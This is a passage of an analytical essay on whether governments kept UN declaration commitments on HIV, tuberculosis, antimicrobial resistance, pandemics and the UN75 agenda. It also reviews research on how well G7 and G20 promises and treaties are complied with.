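| Declaration | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 15 million people on treatment by 2015 | Met: about 17 million |
| 2016 | 30 million people on treatment by 2020 | Missed: about 27 million |
| 2016 | Fewer than 500,000 new infections a year by 2020 | Missed: about 1.5 million |
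| 2021 | 34 million people on treatment by 2025 | Missed: 32.1 million |
| 2021 | Fewer than 370,000 new infections a year by 2025 | Missed: 1.2 million |
| 2021 | Fewer than 250,000 deaths a year by 2025 | Missed: 570,000 |
| 2021 | $29 billion a year for poorer countries by 2025 | Missed: $17.6 billion |

In 2025, HIV treatment reached 94 per cent of its target and funding reached 61 per cent, while new infections were more than three times the limit. Treatment is easier to organise than prevention, because a clinic can count its patients and order their pills. Prevention often depends on helping people whom governments would rather ignore or arrest. In the UN General Assembly's *Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026), governments acknowledge that sex workers, people who inject drugs, men who have sex with men and other high-risk groups, together with their partners, account for 49 per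 cent of new adult infections. Foreign donors also paid for almost 80 per cent of HIV prevention in sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, so prevention there was especially vulnerable to aid cuts.

Despite the missed targets, new infections fell by 43 per cent between 2010 and 2025, and by 59 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. But they rose in Latin America, in Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and in the Middle East and North Africa, where the increase was 77 per cent.

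Governments adopted the latest declaration on 23 June 2026. According to Down To Earth's *HIV funding falls by $1.5 billion, putting 2030 AIDS goal at risk* (2026), an article in an Indian environmental magazine, its targets for 2030 include 40 million people on HIV treatment and 20 million with access to preventive drugs. A new assessment had also reduced the estimated annual need from $29 billion to $21.9 billion. This narrowed the gap between the need and the $17.6 billion available in 2025 from $11.4 billion to $4.3 billion, without any increase in funding.

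The 2026 UN political declaration on HIV/AIDS passed by 149 votes to eight, with 14 abstentions. Cullinan (2026), in *US and Russia Vote Against UN Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS*, lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Burkina Faso, Burundi, North Korea, Niger and Senegal. The United Nations reported that delegates had also voted on the arrangements for the meeting, because they disagreed about how far campaign groups and people at high risk should take part. Support had been wider in 2021, when the vote was 165 to four. Ratevosian, in *Does the UN Political Declaration on HIV/AIDS even matter anymore?*, treats the difference as part of a trend. Governments will review the new promises in 2031, after the 2030 deadline, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly adopts political declaration on HIV/AIDS* (2026).

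### Whether HIV progress needed a declaration

The events that made mass treatment possible were under way before governments adopted the 2001 declaration. Brazil had been giving patients free HIV drugs since 1996. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a year's treatment for $350, when brand-name drugs cost $10,000 or more. In April, after protests in several countries, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law on cheaper medicines. Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global AIDS fund the same month, and the United States made the first government pledge to it in May. The special session that adopted the declaration opened on 25 June.

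Governments backed the fund in the declaration, and it began work as the Global Fund in January 2002. Their endorsement probably helped it raise money, and the spending target gave campaigners a figure to quote to donors. But the fund already had sponsors before the declaration. The largest source of foreign money for treatment was PEPFAR, an American programme that President George W. Bush announced in 2003. The programme seems to have owed more to his advisers, government scientists and evangelical Christians than to the New York declaration.

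One study of PEPFAR comes close to separating the effect of money from that of promises. In 2009 Eran Bendavid and Jayanta Bhattacharya compared the 12 African countries where the programme concentrated with 29 others. After the programme began, deaths from HIV in the 12 countries were about 10 per cent lower than the trend in the others implied, but the share of adults with HIV was no different. The same UN declaration covered both groups, so it cannot explain the difference in deaths. The declaration may still have helped both groups equally or made donors more willing to pay, but the study could not have detected either effect.

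The funding cuts of 2025 were a rougher test of the opposite case, in which the promises of 2021 still stood but the money fell. International funding for HIV dropped by 18 per cent in a year, from $8.8 billion to $7.3 billion. Donor governments' contributions fell by 25 per cent, according to an analysis by UNAIDS and the health research group KFF cited in allAfrica's *Science is Not the Problem* (2026). Down To Earth reports that the share of people receiving preventive drugs dropped by more than half in Cameroon, Nigeria and Zambia. Ethiopia, Uganda, South Africa and Brazil maintained or expanded prevention with their own money and other support.

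In her foreword to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), director Winnie Byanyima credits the growth of treatment to people living with HIV, activists and communities who fought drug monopolies and discrimination. She also writes that the 2026 declaration could prevent 3.2 million infections and 1.3 million deaths by 2030 if governments fulfil it. These figures estimate what the promised services would achieve, not how many of those services governments would provide only because of the declaration.

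Price may matter as much to the next stage of the HIV response as it did in 2001. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. UNAIDS expects generic versions to cost $40 per person per year in eligible poorer countries from 2027. Cheaper drugs, donors and campaigners would probably have produced most of the progress against HIV even without the declarations. The declarations' most distinctive contribution was a common set of targets and reports, which made it harder for governments to hide failing programmes.

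### Tuberculosis: treatment, prevention and money

Tuberculosis, a bacterial disease mainly of the lungs, kills more than a million people a year, though antibiotics can usually cure it in four to six months. At the first UN high-level meeting on the disease, in September 2018, governments pledged to meet targets for treatment, prevention and funding by the end of 2022. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, already counted patients each year, so it could compare the results with the targets.

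| Target for 2018–2022 | Promised | Delivered | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 40 million | 34.0 million | 85% |
| Children among them | 3.5 million | 2.5 million | 71% |
| People with drug-resistant tuberculosis among them | 1.5 million | 0.825 million | 55% |
| People given preventive treatment | 30 million | 15.5 million | 52% |
| People with HIV among them | 6 million | 11.3 million | 188% |
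| Children under five living with a patient | 4 million | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Older people living with a patient | 20 million | 2.0 million | 10% |
| Yearly money for services, by 2022 | $13 billion | $5.8 billion | 45% |
| Yearly money for research | $2 billion | $1.0 billion | 50% |

The percentages come from dividing these rounded figures. WHO puts the share for treatment at 84 per cent.

Treatment came much closer to its target than prevention did, but prevention improved more from its starting point. Health services recorded 6.4 million new patients in 2017. At that pace they would have treated 32 million people in five years without any declaration, so the target required 8 million more. They treated 2 million more, a quarter of the required increase. Preventive treatment reached only about 1.3 million people in 2017, or 6.5 million over five years at the same pace. The target required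 another 23.5 million, and health services reached 9 million of them, or 38 per cent.

The Covid-19 pandemic accounts for part of the shortfall in treatment. The number of new patients fell from 7.1 million in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2020, as clinics closed and people with a cough stayed at home. If it had stayed at 7.1 million a year, the five-year total would have been about 35 million, still well short of 40 million.

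Nearly three quarters of the people who received preventive treatment had HIV. They already visited clinics regularly, and PEPFAR had started a large programme to give them the pills. Reaching the families of tuberculosis patients is much harder, because a health worker has to visit the home, test people who mostly feel well, and persuade them to take medicine for weeks or months. No fund or agency had taken on that task at close to the scale of the target, and only a tenth of the older relatives received treatment. Progress on the Millennium Development Goals was also fastest on targets for which an organisation with money took responsibility.

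Governments fell further short of the funding target than of the other two main targets, treatment and prevention. Spending on tuberculosis services was no higher in 2022 than in 2019. The declaration set a worldwide total but did not divide it among countries, so no government could be shown to have missed its share. Treatment could still expand a little because standard drugs are cheap and most of the money comes from national budgets.

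An effect on tuberculosis deaths is harder to find. Deaths fell by 19 per cent between 2015 and 2022, while WHO's member states were aiming for a 75 per cent fall by 2025. The COVID-19 pandemic pushed deaths up for two years, which makes comparison with the earlier trend unreliable.

At the next high-level meeting, in September 2023, governments raised the targets they had missed. They promised to treat up to 45 million people between 2023 and 2027 and to give preventive treatment to up to 45 million more. They also promised $22 billion a year for services by 2027, nearly four times what was available in 2022. In the first two years, 40 per cent of the period, health services treated about 16.5 million people (37 per cent of the target) and gave preventive treatment to about 10 million (22 per cent). Funding in 2024 was $5.9 billion, barely more than in 2022 and 27 per cent of the amount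 promised for 2027. Governments will review the results in 2028.

### Drug-resistant infections

Bacteria and other microbes can evolve to survive the medicines that used to kill them, especially when people and farm animals take those medicines needlessly. The General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on the problem in September 2016. Governments promised to write national action plans and asked for a group of UN officials and experts to advise on next steps, but they set no numerical targets.

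According to *AMR Awareness Week*, an opinion article in Down To Earth, 178 countries now have a plan for antimicrobial resistance (AMR), but only 11 per cent have set aside a budget for it. A health ministry can write a plan by itself, but to carry it out, it needs money and the cooperation of the agriculture ministry, whose farmers may not want to give up cheap antibiotics.

In September 2024 governments added targets, promising to cut yearly deaths associated with drug-resistant bacteria by 10 per cent by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019. They also set goals of having funded plans in at least 60 per cent of countries by then and providing $100 million in international funding to help. An earlier draft had included a 30 per cent cut in the use of antimicrobial drugs in farming, but the final text referred only to reducing it meaningfully.

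The target for deaths will be difficult to check. "Associated" deaths include everyone who died with a drug-resistant infection, even if an ordinary infection would also have killed them. Resistance itself caused far fewer deaths, 1.27 million in 2019. Researchers estimate both numbers with models, because many countries do not test for resistance routinely. A 10 per cent cut would leave about 4.46 million associated deaths a year. A later estimate put the number at 4.71 million in 2021, so about half of the promised reduction had happened three years before governments made the promise. Part of the fall probably came from pandemic precautions, which also reduced other infections, and later revisions to the models could easily change the estimate by a similar amount.

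There is little sign of faster action so far. Fletcher (2026) writes in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that action lags far behind the commitments, and cites a study that found persistent overuse of antibiotics in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data. A long-delayed meeting of ministers to follow up the 2024 declaration was due to open in Abuja, Nigeria, on 6 December 2026. Its draft text asks governments to recommit to the same goals.

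### A panel seven years in the making

Governments also agreed in 2024 that the world needed an independent panel to assess the evidence on drug resistance. Creating a body is normally the easiest kind of promise to keep, as the 2005 World Summit showed. This one has taken much longer:

- **2019.** The advisory group that governments had requested in 2016 recommended a panel, along with a group of prominent leaders and a partnership forum. The other two bodies now exist, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Independent Panel for Evidence for Action against AMR (IPEA)*.
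- **2020.** WHO consulted governments on the panel's terms. They could not agree, and WHO abandoned the attempt.
- **September 2024.** Governments invited WHO, the UN's food and environment agencies and the World Organisation for Animal Health to establish the panel in 2025.
- **July 2025.** The four organisations opened a new consultation with an eight-page paper.
- **December 2025.** They had planned to launch the panel at the UN Environment Assembly, according to Farmers Review Africa's *UN Multi-Stakeholder Partnership Platform for tackling antimicrobial resistance publishes recommendations*, but the date passed without a launch.
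- **November 2026.** The panel still did not exist. Global Strategy Lab's *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), a notice from a Canadian research centre, expected the four organisations to establish it "later this year".

The main argument was about how much control governments should have over the panel. The first draft gave a large role to a plenary of member states, similar to the one that runs the UN's climate panel. The plenary would have elected the six scientists leading the work. ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists, objected in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that governments had asked for an independent panel and were about to get an intergovernmental one. The next draft left decisions to a committee of 30 experts and gave governments less direct involvement (Global Strategy Lab and ESCMID, 2025).

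Governments are more likely to accept findings that their own representatives have approved, but they can also use that approval to soften conclusions they dislike. *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (Poirier, 2026) lists secure funding and the balance between independence and relevance to policy among the things the panel's designers have to get right. The funding is uncertain too, because the 2024 declaration asks the organisations to use existing resources.

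Another cause of the delay is that the General Assembly invited four organisations to create the panel instead of creating it by its own resolution. Each has its own members and budget, and the World Organisation for Animal Health is not part of the UN. By November 2026 they had at least finished the panel's founding documents, including rules on choosing its members and on conflicts of interest.

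### Pandemics in 2023

The General Assembly held its first high-level meeting on pandemic preparedness on 20 September 2023. By then, Covid-19 deaths had reached at least seven million by official counts, and the true number was probably more than twice that. Eleven governments, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, had objected in writing to that year's health declarations because they wanted stronger language against economic sanctions, but they let the Assembly adopt the texts without a vote in October.

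Governments promised to strengthen surveillance, health systems and access to vaccines, but set almost no numerical targets or deadlines. They also encouraged negotiators at WHO to finish a pandemic treaty by May 2024 and agreed to hold another high-level meeting in 2026. The treaty was finished a year late, and the meeting took place on time. WHO's members had begun work on the treaty in 2021, so the declaration deserves little credit for it.

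Better targets were possible but would have been hard to design. Between pandemics, officials can count laboratories, trained staff and written plans, but these are an imperfect guide to how well a country will cope. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States as the best prepared country in the world. The United States went on to have one of the highest Covid-19 death rates among rich countries.

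### The votes of 2026

Armenia and Rwanda led the negotiations on the second declaration, which governments were due to adopt by consensus at the high-level meeting on 25 September 2026. The United States and a few other governments objected, so the text went back to the General Assembly. On 12 October it passed by 153 votes to three, according to allAfrica. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. The other 35 members did not vote.

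The American delegate had complained of "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus" and of references to unfinished talks on the pandemic treaty. The United States had left WHO that January, and Argentina had also decided to leave, so neither wanted a declaration that gave the agency and its treaty a central place. The same had happened a year earlier with a declaration on chronic diseases and mental health. The United States objected to it at the high-level meeting in September 2025, and the Assembly adopted it by vote that December.

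Votes were becoming common on other subjects too. The Assembly's committee on social and human rights questions voted on 41 of the 56 proposals it considered in late 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The European Union complained that almost every resolution that used to pass by consensus had gone to a vote. The failure of consensus on pandemics is therefore weak evidence that governments had become less interested in pandemics.

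Countries that objected do not have to pay for anything after losing the vote, which matters because the United States has long been the largest donor for health. Negotiators may also have softened the declaration's promises in the hope of consensus, which they did not reach.

allAfrica's *Now Countries Must Make Good On Their Words* reports that a coalition welcomed the declaration but found few measurable or time-bound commitments in it. The coalition's conveners include The Elders, a group of former leaders, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Governments acknowledge, for example, that preparedness is underfunded by about $15 billion a year, but they do not commit to providing the money. They also call for tests, vaccines and treatments to be available within 100 days of a new threat. That target is precise, but companies, regulators and purchasing funds would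 each have to do part of the work, and no government is answerable for all of it.

The coalition wanted every country to have a plan involving all the relevant ministries, and reliable funding for preparation and emergencies. It said it would hold governments to account when they review the declaration during the Assembly's 2028–29 session. Governments are also due to review the Pact for the Future and the Declaration on Future Generations in that session.

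### The unfinished annex

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Unlike the UN declaration, it will bind the states that ratify it. No state can sign it yet, because governments must first agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

The dispute goes back to at least early 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The annex is supposed to settle this. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous microbes. In return, manufacturers that join the system would make 20 per cent of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices.

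Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. allAfrica describes a standoff between developing countries on one side and the United States and some high-income European countries on the other. Developing countries want firm guarantees before they hand over valuable data, while countries with large drug industries worry that strict conditions will slow research or discourage companies from joining. WHO's members are due to consider the annex again in May 2027, or at an earlier special session, according to UA.News' *UN adopts pandemic declaration backed by 153 countries*.

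The UN declaration welcomes the treaty and urges governments to finish the annex, but only WHO's members can settle the terms. Its practical value is as a statement of support. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, used the vote to press governments to complete the talks, according to the Indian newspaper The Tribune (*UNGA adopts pandemic declaration with 153 votes in favour*). Many of the 153 governments that voted for the declaration disagree with each other about the annex, and the vote did not require any of them to compromise. Even if they agree in May 2027, the treaty will take effect only after 60 ratifications, so it may not be in force when governments review the declaration.

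## The UN75 declaration of 2020

The declaration for the UN's 75th anniversary, known as UN75, makes twelve commitments, nearly all of them general. One is "We will be prepared", which leaders promised three years before their first declaration on pandemics. Leaders also made one precise request, for a report within a year, and that request led to the Summit of the Future in 2024.

### Twelve commitments and one request

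The ambassadors of Qatar and Sweden led the negotiations. Their first draft already had the twelve commitments, according to IISD's *Zero Draft of UN Anniversary Declaration Lists 12 Commitments to Action*. In June 2020 they put a revised text under a silence procedure. Six governments, including those of India, Britain and the United States, objected to the words "shared vision of a common future", which resembled a slogan of China's president, Xi Jinping. Negotiators changed the phrase, and IISD reports that they had reached consensus by 7 July. On 21 September leaders adopted the four-page text without a vote (United Nations, 2020). Most took part by video because of the pandemic.

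The table sets each commitment beside the most specific undertaking that leaders attached to it, in the text that the United Nations (2020) published.

| Commitment | Most specific undertaking |
|---|---|
| Leave no one behind | Carry out the Sustainable Development Goals in full and on time |
| Protect the planet | Curb greenhouse gases in line with existing agreements |
| Promote peace | Support the Secretary-General's call for a global ceasefire |
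| Abide by international law | Keep agreements already made |
| Place women and girls at the centre | Accelerate action on equality |
| Build trust | Address the root causes of inequality |
| Improve digital cooperation | Ensure safe and affordable digital access for all |
| Upgrade the UN | "Instil new life" in talks on Security Council reform |
| Ensure sustainable financing | Pay UN dues in full and on time |
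| Boost partnerships | Work with more groups outside government |
| Listen to and work with youth | Engage with young people in a meaningful way |
| Be prepared | Put people at the centre of the response to crises |

The promises on development and UN dues are the easiest to check, and neither was new. Governments had adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, and the Charter already obliged them to pay their dues. The paragraph on preparedness is especially weak, because leaders write that they "need to" strengthen cooperation and that it is "important to" share information, without committing to do either.

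In paragraph 20, leaders asked the Secretary-General to report before the end of the Assembly's 75th session, in September 2021, with recommendations on "current and future challenges". They specified who would report and by when, but left the subject almost entirely open.

### Our Common Agenda

On 10 September 2021, a few days before the deadline, António Guterres presented the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a 60-page report, to the Assembly. The request for the report was open, and he used that freedom to make proposals on artificial intelligence and existential risks, although the 2020 declaration mentions neither AI nor human extinction.

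Guterres acknowledged that earlier texts on future generations, including UNESCO's 1997 declaration, had "not necessarily resulted in meaningful steps". He proposed a new declaration that would build on UNESCO's, a special envoy to represent people born over the coming century, and a "Futures Lab" to help governments assess the long-term effects of their policies. He also invited governments to turn the Trusteeship Council, inactive since 1994, into a forum to act on behalf of future generations.

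Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform for crises of any kind, from a pandemic to a cyberattack or a nuclear event. It would have no permanent staff or building. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold of severity, and the platform would be "triggered automatically" when a crisis passed it. It would bring together leaders, UN agencies, international banks, companies and scientists under rules already agreed on funding, membership and when to stop. Regular exercises would test these arrangements. He also wanted the UN to publish a report on global risks every five years.

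Guterres proposed a Global Digital Compact that would set out shared principles on internet access, personal data and human rights online. He added, in a single sentence, that it could also promote the regulation of AI.

He suggested that leaders settle these questions at a Summit of the Future in September 2023.

### A year's delay

Leaders were already due to meet that month to review the Sustainable Development Goals, and many developing countries did not want a second summit to distract from the first. The Assembly therefore scheduled the Summit of the Future for September 2024. Guterres published 11 policy briefs between March and September 2023 to develop his ideas (IISD, 2025).

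The delay probably affected the outcome on AI. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI an urgent political subject, but Guterres did not set up his advisory body on AI until October 2023. If leaders had met in September 2023 as planned, they might well have adopted a digital compact without an AI panel.

The extra year did not help Guterres's proposals on future generations. The first brief, the United Nations' *To Think and Act for Future Generations* (2023), reported that the plan for the Trusteeship Council "did not find favour" with governments. Guterres asked instead for a commission on future generations, which the Assembly could create without amending the Charter. He noted that at least 394 Assembly resolutions had mentioned future generations since 1961, and warned that without a standing forum governments risked more "strong rhetoric" without practical means to act on it. He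 also wanted them to commit to "the continued existence of humanity", as UNESCO's members had come close to doing in 1997. The 2024 Declaration on Future Generations neither creates the commission nor makes that commitment.

### From proposal to final text

| Proposal | What governments agreed in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted it |
| Global Digital Compact | Adopted it, with a panel and a dialogue on AI |
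| Measures to complement gross domestic product | Asked for an expert group, to be followed by talks between governments |
| Special Envoy for Future Generations | Took note of the proposal |
| Emergency Platform | Asked the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" |
| Summit on the world economy every two years | Noted the idea "with appreciation" |
| Trusteeship Council as a forum for future generations | Nothing |
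| Global plan to vaccinate against Covid-19 | Nothing |

Governments cut the Emergency Platform the most, removing its name, its automatic start and its advance rules. They limited the Secretary-General to his "existing authorities" and added that "national ownership and consent" would guide any response. These conditions suggest that governments did not want a UN official to declare an emergency and convene a global response without their prior agreement. The remaining work is mostly internal. By mid-2025 UN officials had set up a task team and written a short paper listing existing arrangements, according to *Action 54(a)* (2025), the United Nations page that tracks this part of the Pact. They planned to consult governments at the end of that year.

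The plan for an economic summit went through the same process on a smaller scale. Guterres had proposed that leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet every two years with the members of the UN's Economic and Social Council and the heads of the international financial institutions. In the Pact's first draft, governments would "welcome" his decision to convene the meeting. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they only note the initiative with appreciation in the final text. Negotiators also cut the reference to the G20 and the Council's members, so the Pact no longer specifies which leaders would attend.

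Losing the envoy matters less, because a Secretary-General can appoint envoys without a mandate from governments. In March 2025 Guterres said he would appoint one later that year, according to Global Issues. But if governments had endorsed the envoy, as he wanted, the envoy would have had a stronger claim on their attention and money.

Governments weakened some proposals but went further on AI than Guterres had in 2021. They accepted texts, studies and meetings fairly readily, but mostly resisted arrangements that could start work without their approval in each case.

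### Three of the twelve commitments

The commitment to young people has the clearest result. In 2021 Guterres proposed turning the post of youth envoy, which had existed since 2013, into a full office. The Assembly created the UN Youth Office in September 2022, and a year later he chose Felipe Paullier, a Uruguayan official, to lead it. The UN delivered on this commitment, and the steps from the declaration to the office are few and easy to follow. It is much harder to tell whether the office has changed how any government treats young people.

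Governments have broken their promise to pay their UN dues "in full and on time". At the end of 2020 they owed about $800 million to the UN's regular budget. Five years later they owed nearly $1.6 billion, a record. In the 2024 Pact they repeated the promise and added "without conditions". The people who negotiate declarations in New York rarely control the payments, which depend on finance ministries and, in the United States, on Congress.

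The main reforms to pandemic preparedness after Covid-19 began outside the declaration. WHO's members had asked for an independent review of the response in May 2020, four months before the anniversary. Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, proposed the pandemic treaty. The G20 led the push for the World Bank's pandemic fund, which opened in 2022. Leaders had also declared an "urgent need" for fair access to vaccines, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

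The Emergency Platform can most plausibly be traced to the promise to be prepared, since Guterres designed it in response to the declaration. Another possible result is the risk report that the UN published in July 2025. It can inform governments about dangers but does not organise a response, as the platform was meant to.

### Whether another summit counts as delivery

Governments requested a report in the declaration and received it on time. They had not promised a summit, which was Guterres's idea, so the summit is better evidence that they used the report than that they kept a promise. Acting on the report took three years of consultations, resolutions and negotiations.

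Supporters see this as the normal way to build institutions. A vague declaration led to a request, the request led to proposals, and negotiators turned some of these into commitments with dates. Our Future Agenda, a companion project that Guterres requested, welcomed his 2021 report as a new commitment to the 10 billion people expected to be born this century. Guterres could have written a report on his own initiative, but the leaders' request made it harder for reluctant governments to object that he had exceeded his role.

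Critics see one declaration leading to the next. In 2020 leaders promised to revive talks on Security Council reform, and in 2024 they promised to pursue them "without delay". The Earth Negotiations Bulletin observes that the Assembly first agreed on the need for reform in 1993 and that the talks have produced no significant results. In the United Nations' *Pact for the Future Rev.2* (2024), a July draft, governments openly recall their anniversary pledge to "reinvigorate global action". Some diplomats called the Pact "lukewarm" and "disappointing", according to TAG24's *UN adopts pact promising to build "brighter future" for humanity*.

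Guterres asked for $8.5 million to start carrying out the Pact in 2025, but IISD reports that the Assembly's budget committee approved $2.9 million, about a third. The Assembly's president held a series of follow-up discussions that year and devoted the last one to preparing for the Pact's review in 2028, which will come eight years after the original request in 2020.

The critics are right about most of the general commitments, which governments repeated without adding a way to enforce them. Supporters have a better case on AI, where governments negotiated a promise to create a specific body. But the Youth Office, the clearest product of the 2020 declaration so far, did not require the summit, because the Assembly had created it by an ordinary resolution two years before leaders met.

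## Which features go with follow-through

The eight cases, from UNESCO's 1997 declaration to the 2020 anniversary declaration, differ in too many ways to show why governments keep some promises and not others. Researchers have studied larger samples of UN development goals, G7 and G20 promises, treaties and international organisations. Nobody seems to have scored UN summit declarations on a similar scale, so these studies are the nearest available guide.

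### UN goals since the 1960s

Governments have used the UN to set dozens of goals for developing countries, on subjects such as schooling and smallpox. In *Global Goals*, a review for the UN Development Programme, Jolly (2003) sorted these goals into four grades of achievement. He called a goal "largely achieved" if developing countries reached it as a group and a large majority reached it individually. A goal was "considerably achieved" if about half to two thirds of countries reached it, and "partly achieved" if a quarter to a third did.

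| Grade | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Largely achieved | 7 | Eradicating smallpox; wider immunisation of children |
| Considerably achieved | 8 | Faster economic growth in the 1960s; longer life expectancy |
| Partly achieved | 3 | Safe water for all; aid of 0.7 per cent of national income |
| Failed | 6 | Eradicating malaria; fewer maternal deaths |

The top two grades account for 15 of the 24 entries, or 63 per cent. Jolly, a former deputy head of UNICEF, admits that the grades involve some judgement, and he marked generously. He put polio in the top grade because he expected its eradication by 2006, which did not happen. He also rated a cut in child malnutrition "considerably achieved", though it was only about half the size promised. If only the top grade counts as success, the rate falls to 29 per cent.

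Jolly's comparison of two goals for 1990 is more useful than the grades. Governments had promised to provide safe water and sanitation for everyone, and to immunise 80 per cent of children against each of six diseases. Access to safe water more than doubled during the 1980s, but almost no country reached 100 per cent, and people remember the effort as a failure. Immunisation rose from about 20 per cent of children to an apparent 80 per cent, and people remember that campaign as a triumph, although better surveys later lowered the 1990 figure to about 73 per cent. WHO had wanted to aim for all six vaccines for every child, a target the same campaign would have missed.

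Support for countries after governments set a goal also mattered. UNICEF told its offices in some 80 countries to make immunisation a priority. It helped governments write plans, found donors, paid for urgent needs itself and published the results. In 1990 it spent $150 million on immunisation, an eighth of one early estimate of the goal's annual cost. By contrast, WHO and the UN's food agency gave countries little help with the goals of a 1992 nutrition conference. Goals for rich countries, mostly on aid, also did poorly.

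Jolly does not estimate what would have happened without the goals. His list of successes begins with the independence of 85 countries, most of which would probably have left their empires without a UN goal.

### Scoring the G7 and G20

The G7 and G20 are groups of large economies whose leaders, like those at UN summits, issue declarations that no court can enforce. Since 1996, researchers and students at the University of Toronto have scored how well G7 members keep some of the promises in these declarations, and they later began scoring the G20 too. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite of what it promised. The researchers convert the average score into a percentage, with partial compliance counting as 50 per cent.

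The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers 20 of the 148 promises that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Average compliance was 80 per cent, down from 92 per cent for the previous summit but close to the long-run average of 78 per cent given in *G7 France*, a collection from the same research group.

These averages make compliance look better than it was. Each of the eight members, including the European Union, received a score on each of the 20 promises, for 160 scores in total. Members complied fully in 106 cases (66 per cent), partly in 45 and not at all in nine. *AI for global governance* (Rapson and Kirton, 2024) puts full compliance over a longer period at 62 per cent for the G7 and 54 per cent for the G20.

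The easiest promises to keep in the 2026 report were to "promote" investment in quantum technology, support biodiversity, "enhance" border management and help develop infrastructure. All eight members scored full marks on each. The lowest score, 31 per cent, was for a promise to produce a specific document, a roadmap for the trade in critical minerals, and no member fully complied. In *G7 France*, Dobson found a similar pattern in promises on development, where high scores consistently came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control".

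Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* tested which features went with higher compliance scores. It used 5,407 scores for 277 promises from 2008 to 2018 and controlled for economic conditions and the year. Their 2024 paper repeated the test with 7,940 scores and a different method.

| Feature of a G20 promise | Difference in average score, earlier study | Change in odds of compliance, 2024 study | Chance of compliance, starting from 54 per cent |
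|---|---|---|---|
| Names a date | 15 per cent lower | 40 per cent lower | 41 per cent |
| Names a sum of money | Not tested | 55 per cent lower | 35 per cent |
| Uses strong words such as "pledge" | 12 per cent higher | 37 per cent higher | 62 per cent |
| Ministers meet on the same subject | 4 per cent higher | 55 per cent higher (meeting before the summit) | 65 per cent |
| Mentions developing countries | 10 per cent lower | Not given | Not given |

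The last column converts the changes in odds into chances of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 54 per cent chance means odds of 0.54 / 0.46 = 1.17. A 40 per cent cut reduces the odds to 0.70, which is a chance of 0.70 / 1.70, or 41 per cent. The 2024 figures must be changes in odds, because one of them is a 110 per cent increase, for promises on macroeconomic policy, and raising a 54 per cent chance by that much would take it past 100 per cent.

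Kirton and Rapson warn that these links may not be causal. Leaders may write "pledge" when they already plan to act, and may hold a ministers' meeting on a subject they already care about. Together, the measured features explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in the earlier study and 8 per cent in the later one, so whether a G20 government keeps a promise depends mostly on things other than the promise's text.

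### Whether legal force would help

If declarations are weak because nobody can enforce them, treaties should work better. Steven Hoffman, a Canadian health lawyer, led a ten-year review of the evidence on treaties' effects, published in 2022. According to his account, published by Democracy Without Borders, his team searched 11 databases, checked 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They combined the results of the 82 better studies.

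Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. For these subjects, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated through UN agencies also had no measurable effect, and effects seemed to shrink as the number of negotiating governments grew.

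The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results and was linked to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Jolly counted it among the UN's successes because all but one country ratified it within ten years. Both verdicts are defensible, since Jolly measured delivery and Hoffman's team measured effect. The finding of harm is uncertain because nearly every country ratified the convention so quickly that researchers had hardly any countries outside it for comparison.

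Studies in the review, however, found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. If the political act of signing matters more than the legal step of making a treaty binding, declarations may lose less by being non-binding than their critics assume.

Agreements also differ in more than legal force. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* separates an agreement's legal form from how much it demands and whether anybody reviews compliance. A non-binding text can require much more of governments than a binding treaty does. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) collects case studies of binding and non-binding agreements, and judges them by whether they changed behaviour in ways that helped to solve the problem they addressed.

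One non-binding case is the 1987 North Sea declaration, in which ministers from the surrounding countries promised to cut the flow of nutrients into vulnerable parts of the sea by about half between 1985 and 1995. Most countries came close to the target for phosphorus, which they could remove from detergents and at sewage works, but missed it for nitrogen, much of which runs off farmland. The ministers might well have refused to put that target in a treaty.

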